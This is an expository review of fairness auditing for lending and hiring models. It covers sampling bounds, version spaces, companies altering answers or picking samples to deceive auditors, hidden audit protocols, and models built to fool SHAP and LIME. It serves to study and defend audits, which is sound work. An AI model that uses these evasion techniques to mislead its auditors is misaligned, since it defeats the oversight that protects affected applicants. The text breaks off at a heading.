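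A lender that expands to a new region, or keeps the same model through a recession, will also get applicants whose combinations of income and debt were missing from its audit set. The search that Yurochkin and colleagues describe changes audited people's data to reach regions where the model does badly, including regions absent from the audit data, so it can reveal unequal treatment that those data do not show. A "moving budget", measured with the learned distance, limits the size of these changes. This keeps the search among comparable people, but some of them may not be plausible applicants.

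Finally, applicants can change their own data. Someone who knows roughly where the cut-off lies can pay down a credit card before applying or delay a purchase. With a fixed cut-off, a tiny change may turn a rejection into an approval. Wu and colleagues note that a model that satisfies the distance condition and makes randomised decisions offers significant protection against this, since a small change in the data raises the chance of approval only slightly.

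These replies don't justify testing the three-year-old billionaire, but they suggest that an auditor should test a small neighbourhood around each data point without filtering any inputs out. If a failure occurs further away, the auditor should report how likely that input is. A plausibility filter trained on past applicants may discard people who seldom applied because lenders used to turn them away.

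### Whether race or sex can be switched

The gap g(x) also depends on s being able to change while x stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann, a sociologist and law professor at Yale, rejects this as a model of discrimination. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), she discusses a television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. Social scientists do something similar in *audit studies*, which present decision-makers with matched candidates who differ only in a sign of race, such as the name on a CV. She objects that race consists of a long history of social practices, which a name or skin colour merely signals. If the signal changes how people read everything else on the CV, the two candidates were never identical apart from race. This is a different objection from the one that researchers cannot really change a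 person's race.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the argument to algorithms. Its main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal analysis draws one arrow from sex to admission and another path that passes through the choice of department. It finds the "direct" effect by switching sex while holding the department fixed.

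This is legitimate only if the arrows are *modular*, meaning that one can change without altering the others or what the categories mean. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that they are. They ask the reader to imagine calculating the "effect" of being Catholic while holding belief in the resurrection fixed at some other value. That belief is part of what Catholicism is, so it is unclear what the calculation would be about. Similarly, they argue, the fact that more men than women go into mathematics is part of what sex means in our society rather than a separate consequence of a bodily trait.

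They support this by comparing sex to attached earlobes. A person who rejects candidates with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but commits no special wrong against a group, because attached earlobes carry no social meaning. If sex carried no social meaning either, a direct effect of sex on admission would be no worse. It is worse because of the pattern of careers and expectations surrounding sex, which the calculation removes by holding everything else fixed.

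A defender of the gap can answer that a model, unlike an admissions officer, receives a code for s, and an auditor can change that code and nothing else. The resulting gap is a fact about the program, regardless of what sex is. For human decision-makers, the parallel answer is that the experiment changes *perceived* race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers on causation, but they question whether the effect of perceived race is the same thing as discrimination.

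Two audit methods partly answer the objection. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) lets the other features change along with the attribute. Suppose a woman with an income of 40 complains about a refusal, and a causal model estimates that a man otherwise like her would have earned 45. The method compares her treatment with that of men earning around 45 rather than 40. This accounts for the social pattern, but it depends on a causal model that someone must defend. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests more narrowly whether the hiring tool's use of stand-ins for the protected attribute changed a particular decision. The auditor neutralises those features and queries the tool again, which requires neither a similarity measure nor a causal model. But someone must still decide which features are stand-ins, which is close to deciding what the category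 consists of.

The objection seems to weaken the evidence from a small gap much more than from a large one. A large gap shows that the model uses the code for s, but not whether that use is wrong. Dwork and colleagues, for example, mention admissions offices that deliberately add points to disadvantaged students' test scores. A gap of zero shows that the model does not use the code, but the model could still penalise a career break or a women's college.

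### When the audit itself is unstable

Suppose an auditor has settled all this and compares each person with the k nearest others. Errors in the data can still change who those neighbours are. A person's *margin* γ is the distance to their nearest non-neighbour minus the distance to their farthest neighbour, and ε is the farthest that errors move any record (here a size of error, not a tolerance). Maity proves that the neighbours stay the same whenever γ > 4ε.

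The proof uses only the triangle inequality. The distance between two people changes by at most 2ε, because each person's point moves by at most ε. The farthest neighbour can move away by at most 2ε and the nearest non-neighbour can move closer by at most 2ε, so the margin shrinks by at most 4ε. Three points on a line can reach this bound, so the constant 4 can't be made smaller.

For example, if the farthest of five neighbours is at distance 0.30 and the nearest non-neighbour is at 0.38, the margin is 0.08, and the set of neighbours cannot change for any ε below 0.02. At ε = 0.019, the neighbour is at most 0.338 away and the non-neighbour at least 0.342. At ε = 0.03, these bounds are 0.36 and 0.32, so the two can change places.

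The person's audit score is an average of k comparisons, such as 1 minus the difference between the two people's outputs. If the neighbours and the outputs stay the same, so does the score. If the neighbours change, the score changes by at most

(M / k) · |R|,

where M is the largest size a single comparison can have and R is the set of people who left or joined the neighbourhood. Replacing one neighbour out of five counts twice, once for the person who left and once for the one who joined, so with M = 1 the bound is (1/5) · 2 = 0.4. That is exact for comparisons that run from −1 to 1. For comparisons between 0 and 1, a single replacement can really move the average by only 0.2.

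These are worst cases, so Maity also defines *audit volatility*, the expected absolute change in a person's score when the data move at random, averaged over everyone in the dataset. The experiments used a logistic regression on three standard datasets covering income (Adult), bank marketing (Bank) and reoffending (COMPAS), with ten neighbours per person and 30 random trials. The results below are for the largest error tested, ε = 0.20.

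| Dataset | People who kept all ten neighbours | Average size of R | Audit volatility | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 77% | 0.52 | 0.0024 | 0.052 |
| Bank | 71% | 0.63 | 0.0015 | 0.063 |
| COMPAS | 52% | 2.20 | 0.0043 | 0.220 |

Nearly half the people in the COMPAS data had at least one neighbour replaced, yet the average score moved by less than half a percentage point. This is probably because a logistic regression gives similar outputs to people close together, so a new neighbour compares much like the old one. Scores might change more for a model with sharp local jumps, which is the kind of model a neighbourhood audit most needs to catch. Scores based on the median neighbour were steadier than scores based on the worst one, though an auditor looking for individual unfairness would want to see the worst neighbour.

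Two limits affect how far these results apply to real errors. Maity moves people's positions but keeps each person's output fixed. In practice, the model usually receives the wrong income too, and its output changes. The errors tested were also small and numerical. The experiments code each category as a set of zeros and ones, so recording someone under the wrong occupation changes two entries by 1 and moves the record by √2, or about 1.41, which is seven times the largest error in the table.

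## What the answers on an audit sample establish

A group average is much easier to establish than fairness around each person. Suppose the auditor draws 738 people at random from all of a lender's group B applicants, and the model approves 300 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random draws, limits the chance that the approval rate p̂ in a sample of n people differs from the group's true rate p by t or more:

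P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

With n = 738 and t = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.05, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is within 0.05 of 300/738, or between about 0.36 and 0.46.

The formula does not depend on the number of features or the model's smoothness, so the model may jump between any two of the sampled people without making the estimate worse. The smoothness bound, by contrast, needed a grid of about 10¹⁷ points for ten features. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two estimated rates, and both can be wrong. With n people in each group, applying the inequality to this difference bounds the probability of an error of t or more by 2 exp(−nt²). An estimate within 0.05 at 95% confidence therefore takes 1,476 people per group, and one within 0.01 takes 25 times as many.

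A random sample can also bound how often the sensitive attribute changes an individual's decision. If the auditor switches the attribute for each of the 738 people and no decision changes, then with 95% confidence a switch would change the decision for at most 0.41% of the whole group. Inputs not in the sample count toward this bound only as often as real applicants have them. In a group of 100,000 applicants, 0.41% could still be about 400 people, and the auditor can't tell from the sample who they are.

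Some audits only need to decide whether the gap exceeds a tolerance. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026), the auditor weighs the evidence after every answer and stops once it clearly favours one verdict. When a model's gap was close to the tolerance, the auditor often ran out of queries before reaching a verdict. Testing for equal opportunity took more data than testing for demographic parity because only people with a good true outcome count. If three in five applicants would repay, an auditor who needs 1,476 repayers from a group must sample about 2,460 of its members.

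The sampling guarantee applies only if the auditor draws the sample at random from the people the model serves and sees the same answers those people would get. After the audit, the same model must also still be used on the same population.

A change in the population does limited damage, much less than the other premises can do if they fail. If a tenth of next year's applicants in group B are of a kind that never applied before, the group's approval rate can move by at most 0.1. If the same happens in group A too, the gap between the two rates can move by at most 0.2.

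### A model that changes after the audit

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked how much an audit still establishes if the company later changes its model. They assume the new model must give the audited people the same answers as the old one. If it didn't, the auditor could find out by repeating the questions.

Let h* be the audited model, S the audit set and H the class of models that the company might use, such as all linear scores with a cut-off. The *version space* is the set of models in H that agree with every audited answer:

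H(h*, S) = {h in H : h(x) = h*(x) for every x in S}

Let μ(h) be the signed gap of model h, meaning group A's approval rate minus group B's. An estimate μ̂ is *manipulation-proof* to within ε if |μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h in the version space, whereas an ordinary estimate only has to be close to μ(h*).

Random sampling can meet the ordinary standard but fail the stricter one. In Yan and Zhang's example, every model in H rejects all of group B, so the gap equals group A's approval rate. Group A has 2n members, H contains a model for every possible pattern of decisions about them, and the auditor samples n. If n = 400 and the model approves 200 of the people sampled, the auditor estimates a gap of 0.5. The models in the version space all give these same 400 answers but can treat the other 400 people in any way, so their gaps range from 200/800 = 0.25 to 600/800 = 0.75.

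An auditor who knows more about H can do better. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender uses a linear score with a cut-off, and that incomes run from $0 to $100,000. For a given group and debt, approvals then start at a single income, and each query halves the interval containing it. Seven queries narrow the interval to less than $1,000. Three such searches, two for group B at different debts and one for group A, approximately locate the whole rule, including the 6-point bonus. Any other linear model that agrees with those 21 answers has nearly the same cut-offs, and so nearly the same gap.

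For the general case, Yan and Zhang describe a strategy that chooses each query so that the less helpful answer leaves as few further queries as possible. It stops when all the models still consistent with the answers have gaps within 2ε of one another, and the auditor reports the midpoint of their range. No deterministic strategy needs fewer queries in the worst case, but finding the best query is computationally intractable, so they also give a practical approximation.

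Clever questioning is useless against a sufficiently flexible model, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved. Suppose H contains every possible assignment of decisions to inputs, and the audit set contains a share α of group A and a share β of group B. The distance between the largest and smallest signed gaps in the version space is then

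2 − (α + β).

The largest gap comes from approving every unaudited member of group A and rejecting every unaudited member of group B, and the smallest from the reverse. The audited answers contribute equally to both, so the range between them is (1 − α) + (1 − β), where α and β are the audited fractions of the two groups. This range depends on how many people the auditor asked about in each group, but not on who they were or what the answers were, so no strategy for choosing them can beat a random sample with the same number from each group. An audit of 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2. An auditor who does not know which class of model the company uses faces the same range.

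Real models cannot fit every pattern, so Godinot and colleagues measured how close they come. They defined a model class's *capacity*, based on Rademacher complexity, as how well its best model can match random labels. They tried 500 settings of linear models, small neural networks, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees on three datasets, with a tenth of the data in the audit set. The range of gaps consistent with the answers grew with capacity. This range came close to 2 on the Adult data and a dataset of student results. On COMPAS, every class had a capacity below about 0.2 and the effect was weaker.

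On Adult and COMPAS, the settings that predicted best on new data left almost no room for change, so a company that only wants an accurate model will often choose one that is easy to audit. But in most cases, the settings hardest to audit reduced accuracy by less than 1%, so wanting an accurate model would not stop a company from choosing them.

For model classes between linear models and models that can fit anything, the number of queries an audit needs depends on the class. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) derives this number from how well a class can single out particular comparisons between people in different groups, answering a question Yan and Zhang left open. The paper also shows that an auditor can estimate the gap accurately while many different models remain possible, so an audit doesn't need to reconstruct the company's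 model.

How much change must a limited audit leave possible? Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, give a lower bound for models that can fit any pattern. Even if the auditor picks the audit set as well as possible, a later model that agrees with all the audited answers can increase the gap by at least

(N − B) / s_max

or by 0 if B is larger than N. Here B is the number of audited answers and s_max is the size of the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if they changed, namely the rejected members of the favoured group and the approved members of the other group.

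Suppose two groups of 500 people each have 200 approvals, so the gap in approval rates is 0 at the audit, which covers 200 answers. If the later model favours group A, N counts the 300 rejected people in group A and the 200 approved people in group B, so the gap can reach (500 − 200)/500 = 0.6. For instance, if the auditor asked about all 200 approved members of group B, the later model must still approve them, but it can also approve everyone in group A. The approval rates are then 1.0 for group A and 0.4 for group B.

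An ordinary audit allows a larger gap than this. If the auditor takes 100 people from each group and the gap in the sample matches the true gap of 0, only 100 of the 200 answers limit a shift towards group A. Verma and colleagues' bound for such balanced samples is then 0.8. The auditor also does not know which group a later model will favour. By Godinot and colleagues' formula, any 200 answers here leave a range of 1.6 in the possible gaps, so some model in the version space has a gap of at least 0.8 in one direction or the other.

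The bound is close to 1 when the population is much larger than the audit sample. With 500,000 people in each group, 40% approvals and 738 audited people per group, it is (500,000 − 1,476)/500,000, or about 0.997. This sample is large enough to estimate each approval rate to within 0.05, but it rules out almost nothing about a later model that gives the same answers for the audited people.

These are worst cases, and a lender that retrains in good faith is unlikely to come near them. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, which cannot fit every pattern, the increases stayed below the theoretical values. A fresh random sample of the new version's answers, as large as the original sample, restores the guarantee. Because Local Law 144 audits are yearly, a model that changes between audits can be in use for months when only the previous version's answers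 have been checked.

The audited answers establish even less about any one person. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a flexible enough model can give one person any score without changing anyone else's, except the scores of people it cannot distinguish from that person. A model is flexible enough, roughly, if it has at least as many adjustable parameters as there are people with scores. On four standard datasets, including COMPAS and Adult, the paper's experiments could reverse the decision for any individual in the validation data, with one exception, while keeping the Brier loss within 1% of its original value. Without some knowledge of the model's smoothness, a fair decision for an audited person is therefore no evidence about an applicant with similar data.

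### Answers and samples that the company controls

The company may know which questions come from an auditor. In an audit set with 200 people from each group, one altered answer moves a group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005. Two altered answers among the 400 can therefore hide a gap of 0.01, as Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, point out. In general, hiding the part of a gap that exceeds the tolerance takes at least

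(true gap − tolerance) × n_min

altered answers, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. An audit with few members of a minority is therefore especially fragile. If the minority makes up 40 of the 400 people, one altered answer moves its rate by 0.025.

Companies have treated investigators' questions differently from other people's. Godinot and colleagues describe a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used in its public ad library and deleted the scam ads those searches would have found. Other discrepancies may be accidental. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions inconsistencies in data that Meta gave to researchers, and a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that was criticized because the algorithm behaved differently before and during the study.

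The choice of people in an audit sample can mislead an auditor as much as the answers can. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies audits in which the company picks a sample of its data for the auditor, and a supervisor with the full dataset checks whether the sample is representative. The researchers applied seven statistical tests and recorded the highest impact ratio among the samples that no test rejected. Some of these samples contained altered records, while others only over-represented certain people.

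| Dataset and prediction task | Impact ratio in the full data | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| US census: employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| US census: income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| US census: moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| US census: public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | none |
| US census: travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
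| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On three of the seven datasets, an unrepresentative sample reached a ratio of 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule, at both sample sizes without failing any test. Two of these datasets already had fairly high ratios. In the third, on bank fraud, only about 1% of people have a positive outcome, so a few records determine the ratio. The figures are the best of many draws by someone who knows which tests the supervisor will use, so a company would seldom reach them by accident.

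The larger sample left less room for manipulation on every dataset. Samples that stayed close to the original data by one measure of distance often failed a test based on another, so it helps to use several tests. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors not let the company choose the sample freely, and that they keep the right to see the full dataset or ask for more of it. When a Local Law 144 audit uses historical data, it is important to know who extracted the records and whether any are missing.

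Honest auditors can also end up with a poor sample. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) split a dataset of online comments among 20 simulated auditors. Each auditor estimated the demographic parity gap, which ranges from −1 to 1, of a language model that labelled comments as toxic. When all the auditors held a similar mix of comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14. When the mixes differed strongly, the span was 1.81, and many auditors got the sign of the gap wrong.

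The auditors can fix this by adding up their counts of how many people they asked about in each group and how many of those got a positive decision. The pooled gap is then the same as if one auditor had held all the data. However, two dishonest auditors out of 22 could move the pooled estimate from −0.23 into the range that counted as fair. Biswas and colleagues propose that auditors report in rounds of fixed size and give less weight to colleagues whose reports are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. This cut the error by up to 78% on average. Even with 49% dishonest auditors, no moderately or very unfair model passed, but models close to the tolerance remained hard to judge.

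### Hidden questions and private knowledge

An auditor who already knows some of the true answers can use them as a check. Suppose the audit set has n people, the company has altered m answers, and the auditor has reliable answers to k of the questions, perhaps from using the public service as an ordinary customer. If the company cannot tell which questions these are, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is

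1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

If a company alters two of 400 answers, even 50 check questions have only a 22% chance of detecting it. The chance rises if the company has to alter more answers, and Godinot and colleagues designed their 2026 protocol to force it to do so.

The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The company runs its model on all of them, stores the answers and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of them, which prevents later changes. The auditor then picks the audit set at random from the candidates and fetches only those answers by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic way to read a database entry without revealing which one. The company doesn't know which answers count, so it would have to reduce the gap across all the candidates. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which protects the company's trade secrets.

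Godinot and colleagues simulated a company that hides half of its gap, with audit sets half the size of the candidate sets. They assumed the company fails to recognise a check question 80% of the time. The last column gives the chance of detection with 50 check questions.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Gap before alteration | Altered answers, known → hidden audit set | Chance of detection, known → hidden audit set |
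|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 → 156 | 68% → 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 → 79 | 44% → 68% |
| Credit card default, education | 0.044 | 27 → 107 | 15% → 27% |
| Credit card default, marriage | 0.009 | 14 → 56 | 8% → 15% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.008 | 7 → 26 | 1.5% → 2.8% |

Hiding the audit set roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases, but the chance stayed low where the gap was small. The cryptography takes little time. Fetching one answer takes 28 milliseconds from a 128-megabyte database and under four seconds from an 8-gigabyte one.

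The company still knows the candidate set and could give fair answers on all of it while treating other applicants differently. The method therefore works only as well as the candidates represent the people the model serves. It also still leaves the inputs around the candidates untested.

An auditor's private knowledge can also help when the questions aren't hidden. In the method of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the auditor collects a dataset with known true outcomes and works out how often a competent model should get them wrong. If the company's answers are wrong more often than that, the auditor suspects that the company has altered them. The auditor must keep secret what it considers plausible, because a company that knows this can find answers that look both plausible and fair whenever such answers exist.

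Keeping the auditor's data secret is not always enough to detect manipulated answers. The chance of detection grows with the ratio of the unfairness in that data to the error rate the auditor tolerates. The chance is zero if the true outcomes already satisfy demographic parity, because the answers can then be moved towards parity without moving away from those outcomes.

In experiments on US employment records and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups. Honest models got about 10% to 20% of the answers wrong, and altered answers are hard to tell apart from those errors. In three of the four set-ups, some unfairness stayed undetectable even with 5,000 audited answers. The exception was predicting whether the person in a photograph is smiling, an easy task on which honest models make few mistakes. Predicting who will repay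 a loan is probably closer to the hard tasks.

### What each level of access reveals

So far the auditor has only been able to ask questions and read answers, which researchers call *black-box* access. *Access Denied* (2025) contrasts this with *white-box* access to the whole model, including its weights, and *grey-box* access to some of its inner workings. *Outside-the-box* access covers documentation, methods and internal evaluations. The paper attributes many disputes over past audits' methods largely to limited access.

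The smallest addition to seeing a model's decisions is seeing the scores behind them. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that scores could greatly reduce the number of queries for demographic parity, but helped little when the gap was close to the tolerance and did not reliably speed up audits of equal opportunity. A gap in average scores is also not the same as a gap in decisions. If every applicant in group A scored 31 and every applicant in group B scored 29, the lender with a cut-off of 30 would have a score gap of only 2 points but a demographic parity gap of 1.

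Access also matters when a company can choose among many equally good models. Chou and colleagues fitted more than 2,000 models to each of four datasets and kept those whose Brier loss was within 1% of a reference model's. At least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision for 5% of people on Adult, 13% on home-equity credit applications, 38% on COMPAS and 49% on German credit data. Adding checks on calibration, ranking accuracy and the impact ratio reduced these shares to 3%, 9%, 23% and 35%. In any of these remaining cases, a company could pick a model that gives the decision it wants and still pass an audit of the impact ratio.

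Chou and colleagues describe which kinds of access would reveal such a choice and which would reveal edits to a model's parameters after training. Each row of the table adds to the access in the row above.

| What the auditor receives | Reveals edited parameters? | Reveals a model picked for its result? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and recorded outputs | no | no |
| The right to query the model | no | no |
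| Training data and code | yes | no |
| A plan for choosing the model, registered in advance | yes | yes |

An auditor cannot detect edited parameters by querying the model, because the edited model answers consistently, but can detect them by rerunning the training code, which produces the original model. Rerunning the code does not reveal whether the company hand-picked the model, because it reproduces the chosen model exactly and gives no record of the discarded candidates. Only a plan that the company registered before training shows which models it meant to compare and how it meant to choose among them.

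Current rules seldom go this far. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in areas such as credit, hiring, insurance and bail. The rules in every area require some documentation, and in most areas a regulator or court can ask to test the model or see its data and code. None of the rules require registration in advance, although some researchers register their studies voluntarily.

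Auditors also need resources to use greater access. For instance, a regulator that receives a lender's training code needs the means to run it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats access, data and computing power as joint constraints and examines how much extra data and computation help at each level of access. Godinot and colleagues (2024) urge regulators either to obtain more than black-box access or to require certificates from companies, which would shift most of the computation to the company.

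Advance registration suits one-off analyses, such as a statistical model that an expert witness presents in court. It is harder for a lender that updates its model every few weeks and may change what the model predicts. Chou and colleagues recommend that such companies keep a dated copy of every version, so that a rejected applicant can have the decision reviewed with the model that made it.

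## Feature-importance scores as evidence of fairness

An auditor can also ask why a model decided as it did, and a low importance score for sex looks like direct evidence that sex played no part. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (2025) describes SHAP as a popular way to explain complex models and notes that researchers have used it to find which features contribute to bias. The inference from a low score to a fair model has three premises:

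1. The importance score for sex shows how much the decision depends on sex at that person.
2. If the score is low for every audited person, the model depends little on sex overall.
3. A model that does not depend on sex has fair outcomes.

All three can fail even when nobody has tampered with the model.

### What one score measures

For the lender's model, the gradient method gives group membership an importance of 6 for every applicant, which is exactly how much switching groups changes the score. A common variant, *gradient times input*, multiplies the derivative by the feature's value. With group A coded as 1 and group B as 0, it gives 6 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. Applicant B3 therefore gets an importance of 0 for group membership, even though the lender refused B3 only for lack of those 6 points. If the lender coded the groups as 1 and −1 instead, the importances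 for the same model would be 3 and −3.

SHAP scores depend on the reference group. For the lender, the SHAP share for group membership is 6 · (s − s̄), where s̄ is the proportion of the reference group that belongs to group A. With the ten applicants as the reference, this is 3 for group A and −3 for group B. If 90% of the reference group belonged to group A, the shares would be 0.6 and −5.4. If everyone in it belonged to group B, the share would be 0 for every member of group B. The auditor therefore needs to choose and state the reference group.

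Real models have the same problem. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applied four methods to one prediction by a neural network that diagnoses diabetes. Gradients ranked a measure of family history first, while SHAP ranked glucose first. Body mass index counted against the diagnosis according to SHAP, but in favour of it according to LIME and *integrated gradients*, a method that adds up the derivative along a straight path from a baseline input to the patient's data. The model and the patient were the same, so at most one of these accounts can be the one correct description of how the decision depends on body mass index.

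### Networks that rank sex last

Dimanov and colleagues compared ordinary networks with their altered ones, which have almost no local sensitivity to a sensitive attribute at the training points. They tested ten combinations of a dataset (Adult, German credit, bank marketing or COMPAS) and a sensitive attribute (age, sex, race or marital status). They scored the features with six methods: gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method for neural networks.

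The table gives the results for sex on the Adult training data, averaged over ten networks with five hidden layers. Rank 0 is the most important feature.

| Method | People with sex among the top five features, ordinary → altered | Average rank of sex, ordinary → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1,985 → 0.1 | 6.6 → 12.6 |
| Gradient times input | 4,485 → 3 | 4.3 → 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 4,510 → 5 | 3.9 → 11.4 |
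| LIME | 4,029 → 29 | 4.4 → 10.6 |
| SHAP | 3,821 → 0.1 | 4.5 → 12.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2,904 → 0 | 5.6 → 12.6 |

All six methods moved sex to or near the bottom of the ranking, so an auditor who ran several of them to check for agreement would have found it. For sex on the Adult data, the altered networks' test accuracy fell by 2.7 points and 10.3% of their decisions changed, averaged over ten network depths. Across all ten combinations, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points and 7% to 19% of decisions changed. Dimanov and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small. Changing one decision in ten is a large effect for the people concerned, but an auditor who sees only the altered network has no unaltered version to compare it with.

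Testing a fresh sample of people would not have exposed these networks. Dimanov and colleagues also scored people whom neither network had seen in training, and the scores were still low. On the Adult data, their measure of remaining sensitivity to sex was 0.110 for the training data and 0.111 for new people, and the two figures were also close for the other nine combinations. New people also have one of the two codes for s, and the output is flat at both codes, as on the steep curve described earlier.

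The low scores could mean that the altered networks had stopped using the attribute. As one of two checks, Dimanov and colleagues trained further networks with the attribute held constant, so that these networks could not use it. With five hidden layers, the altered networks were clearly more accurate than the constant-attribute networks and nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones, so they must still have used the attribute. Their advantage over the constant-attribute networks grew with depth.

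The other check was a *partial dependence plot*. To make one, the auditor sets the sensitive attribute to one value for everybody, averages the model's outputs, repeats this for the other values and plots the averages. The plots showed that the output could vary a great deal with the attribute. The method needs no retraining, but averaging can hide effects that cancel. If switching sex raises the output by 0.3 for half the people and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half, the plot is flat. The gap g(x) uses the same queries but avoids this problem because the auditor computes it for each person before averaging.

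It is less clear whether the altered networks treated the groups worse, and two published versions of the paper describe this differently. In the workshop version, Dimanov and colleagues wrote that the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity were more often larger in the altered networks. In the conference version, they wrote that the ordinary networks had the larger gaps on both metrics. Both versions report no consistent pattern across datasets. According to an appendix to the workshop version, altered networks with up to five hidden layers were consistently more unfair, while deeper ones were more unfair on some metrics and less on others. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that low scores accompany extra unfairness, but much stronger evidence that the scores can collapse whether the gaps grow or shrink.

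### Queries on inputs that describe nobody

LIME and SHAP have a further weakness, because they query the model on altered copies of a person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) used a form of LIME that adds random noise to every feature, so a copy of a defendant may have 2.4 previous arrests. They found that LIME's copies of COMPAS defendants were distributed very differently from the real defendants. SHAP replaces some of the person's features with values from the reference group, which can give a 19-year-old the criminal record of a 50-year-old. Both methods' scores therefore depend heavily on how the model treats off-data inputs, which may have little to do with how it treats real people.

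The test used models that decide by the sensitive attribute alone when a record looks real, and by an unrelated feature when it does not. On COMPAS, such a model rates all Black defendants, and only them, as high-risk. The table shows how the two methods explained these models' decisions about people whose records were held out of training.

| Dataset | LIME ranks the unrelated feature first | SHAP does not rank the sensitive attribute first |
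|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race) | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (share of white residents) | 100% | 100% |
| German credit (sex) | 91% | 85% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's coefficient for race was −0.42 for an openly biased model and 0 for the model with two kinds of behaviour, even though both models decided the case by race.

SHAP was somewhat harder to mislead. Because its shares must add up to a fixed total, it spreads that total over several features when no single one accounts for the output. When the off-data behaviour depended on two unrelated features instead of one, SHAP still ranked the sensitive attribute first for about a third of people in the COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets. The models that misled SHAP also agreed with the openly biased models less often, on 75% to 91% of real people, depending on the dataset.

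The models still misled LIME and SHAP when LIME's settings or the number of reference points in SHAP changed. Switching methods sometimes helped, since the models that misled LIME did not mislead SHAP, and those that misled SHAP had mixed effects on LIME. A disagreement between the two methods is therefore worth investigating. An ordinary group audit would also have caught the COMPAS model, because its high-risk rates are close to 100% for one group and 0% for the other. The experiments show that importance scores are unreliable on their own, but not that such models would pass an audit that also looked at outcomes.

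Gradient methods make no altered copies, but they too depend on the model's behaviour away from real people. Real data often lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than there are features, and training determines the model's behaviour only along that surface. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that for any model and any chosen set of explanations, there is a second model that gives every real person the same output but has gradients close to the chosen explanations. If there are D features and the surface has d dimensions, the mean squared error between the gradients and the chosen explanations is at most d/D, on a scale with a maximum of 1. This bound can be tiny for an image with thousands of pixels, but it is 0.3 for ten loan features on a three-dimensional surface, so the theorem gives a weaker guarantee for tabular data.

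Two lending models can give every applicant the same score but differ in how important sex appears. In one example, a lender's score is 0.9 times the applicant's sex (1 for men and −1 for women) plus 0.1 times income. The lender also records tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. A second model keeps the same weight on sex but puts 2.1 on income and −5 on tax. It gives every real applicant the same score as the first, because 2.1 − 5 · 0.4 = 0.1. Sex accounts for 90% of the total size of the weights in the first model but only 11% in the second. The data can't distinguish the two models, so overlapping features can distort importance scores without anyone intending it.

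Anders and colleagues' remedy keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. Income and tax always move together in the ratio 1 to 0.4. After the correction, the weights in both models' explanations are about 0.086 on income, about 0.034 on tax and 0.9 on sex, so sex has by far the largest weight in each. In experiments on images, the corrected explanations were much harder to manipulate, even when models were trained specifically to manipulate them.

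The auditor must estimate these directions from data, for example by fitting a flat surface through a person's nearest neighbours. If those neighbours are all of the same sex, sex does not change along the fitted surface, and the corrected score for sex is 0 for any model. The remedy therefore deals with overlapping features, but probably not with a model whose output is flat at both values of s and steep in between.

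### Explanations that rely on real people

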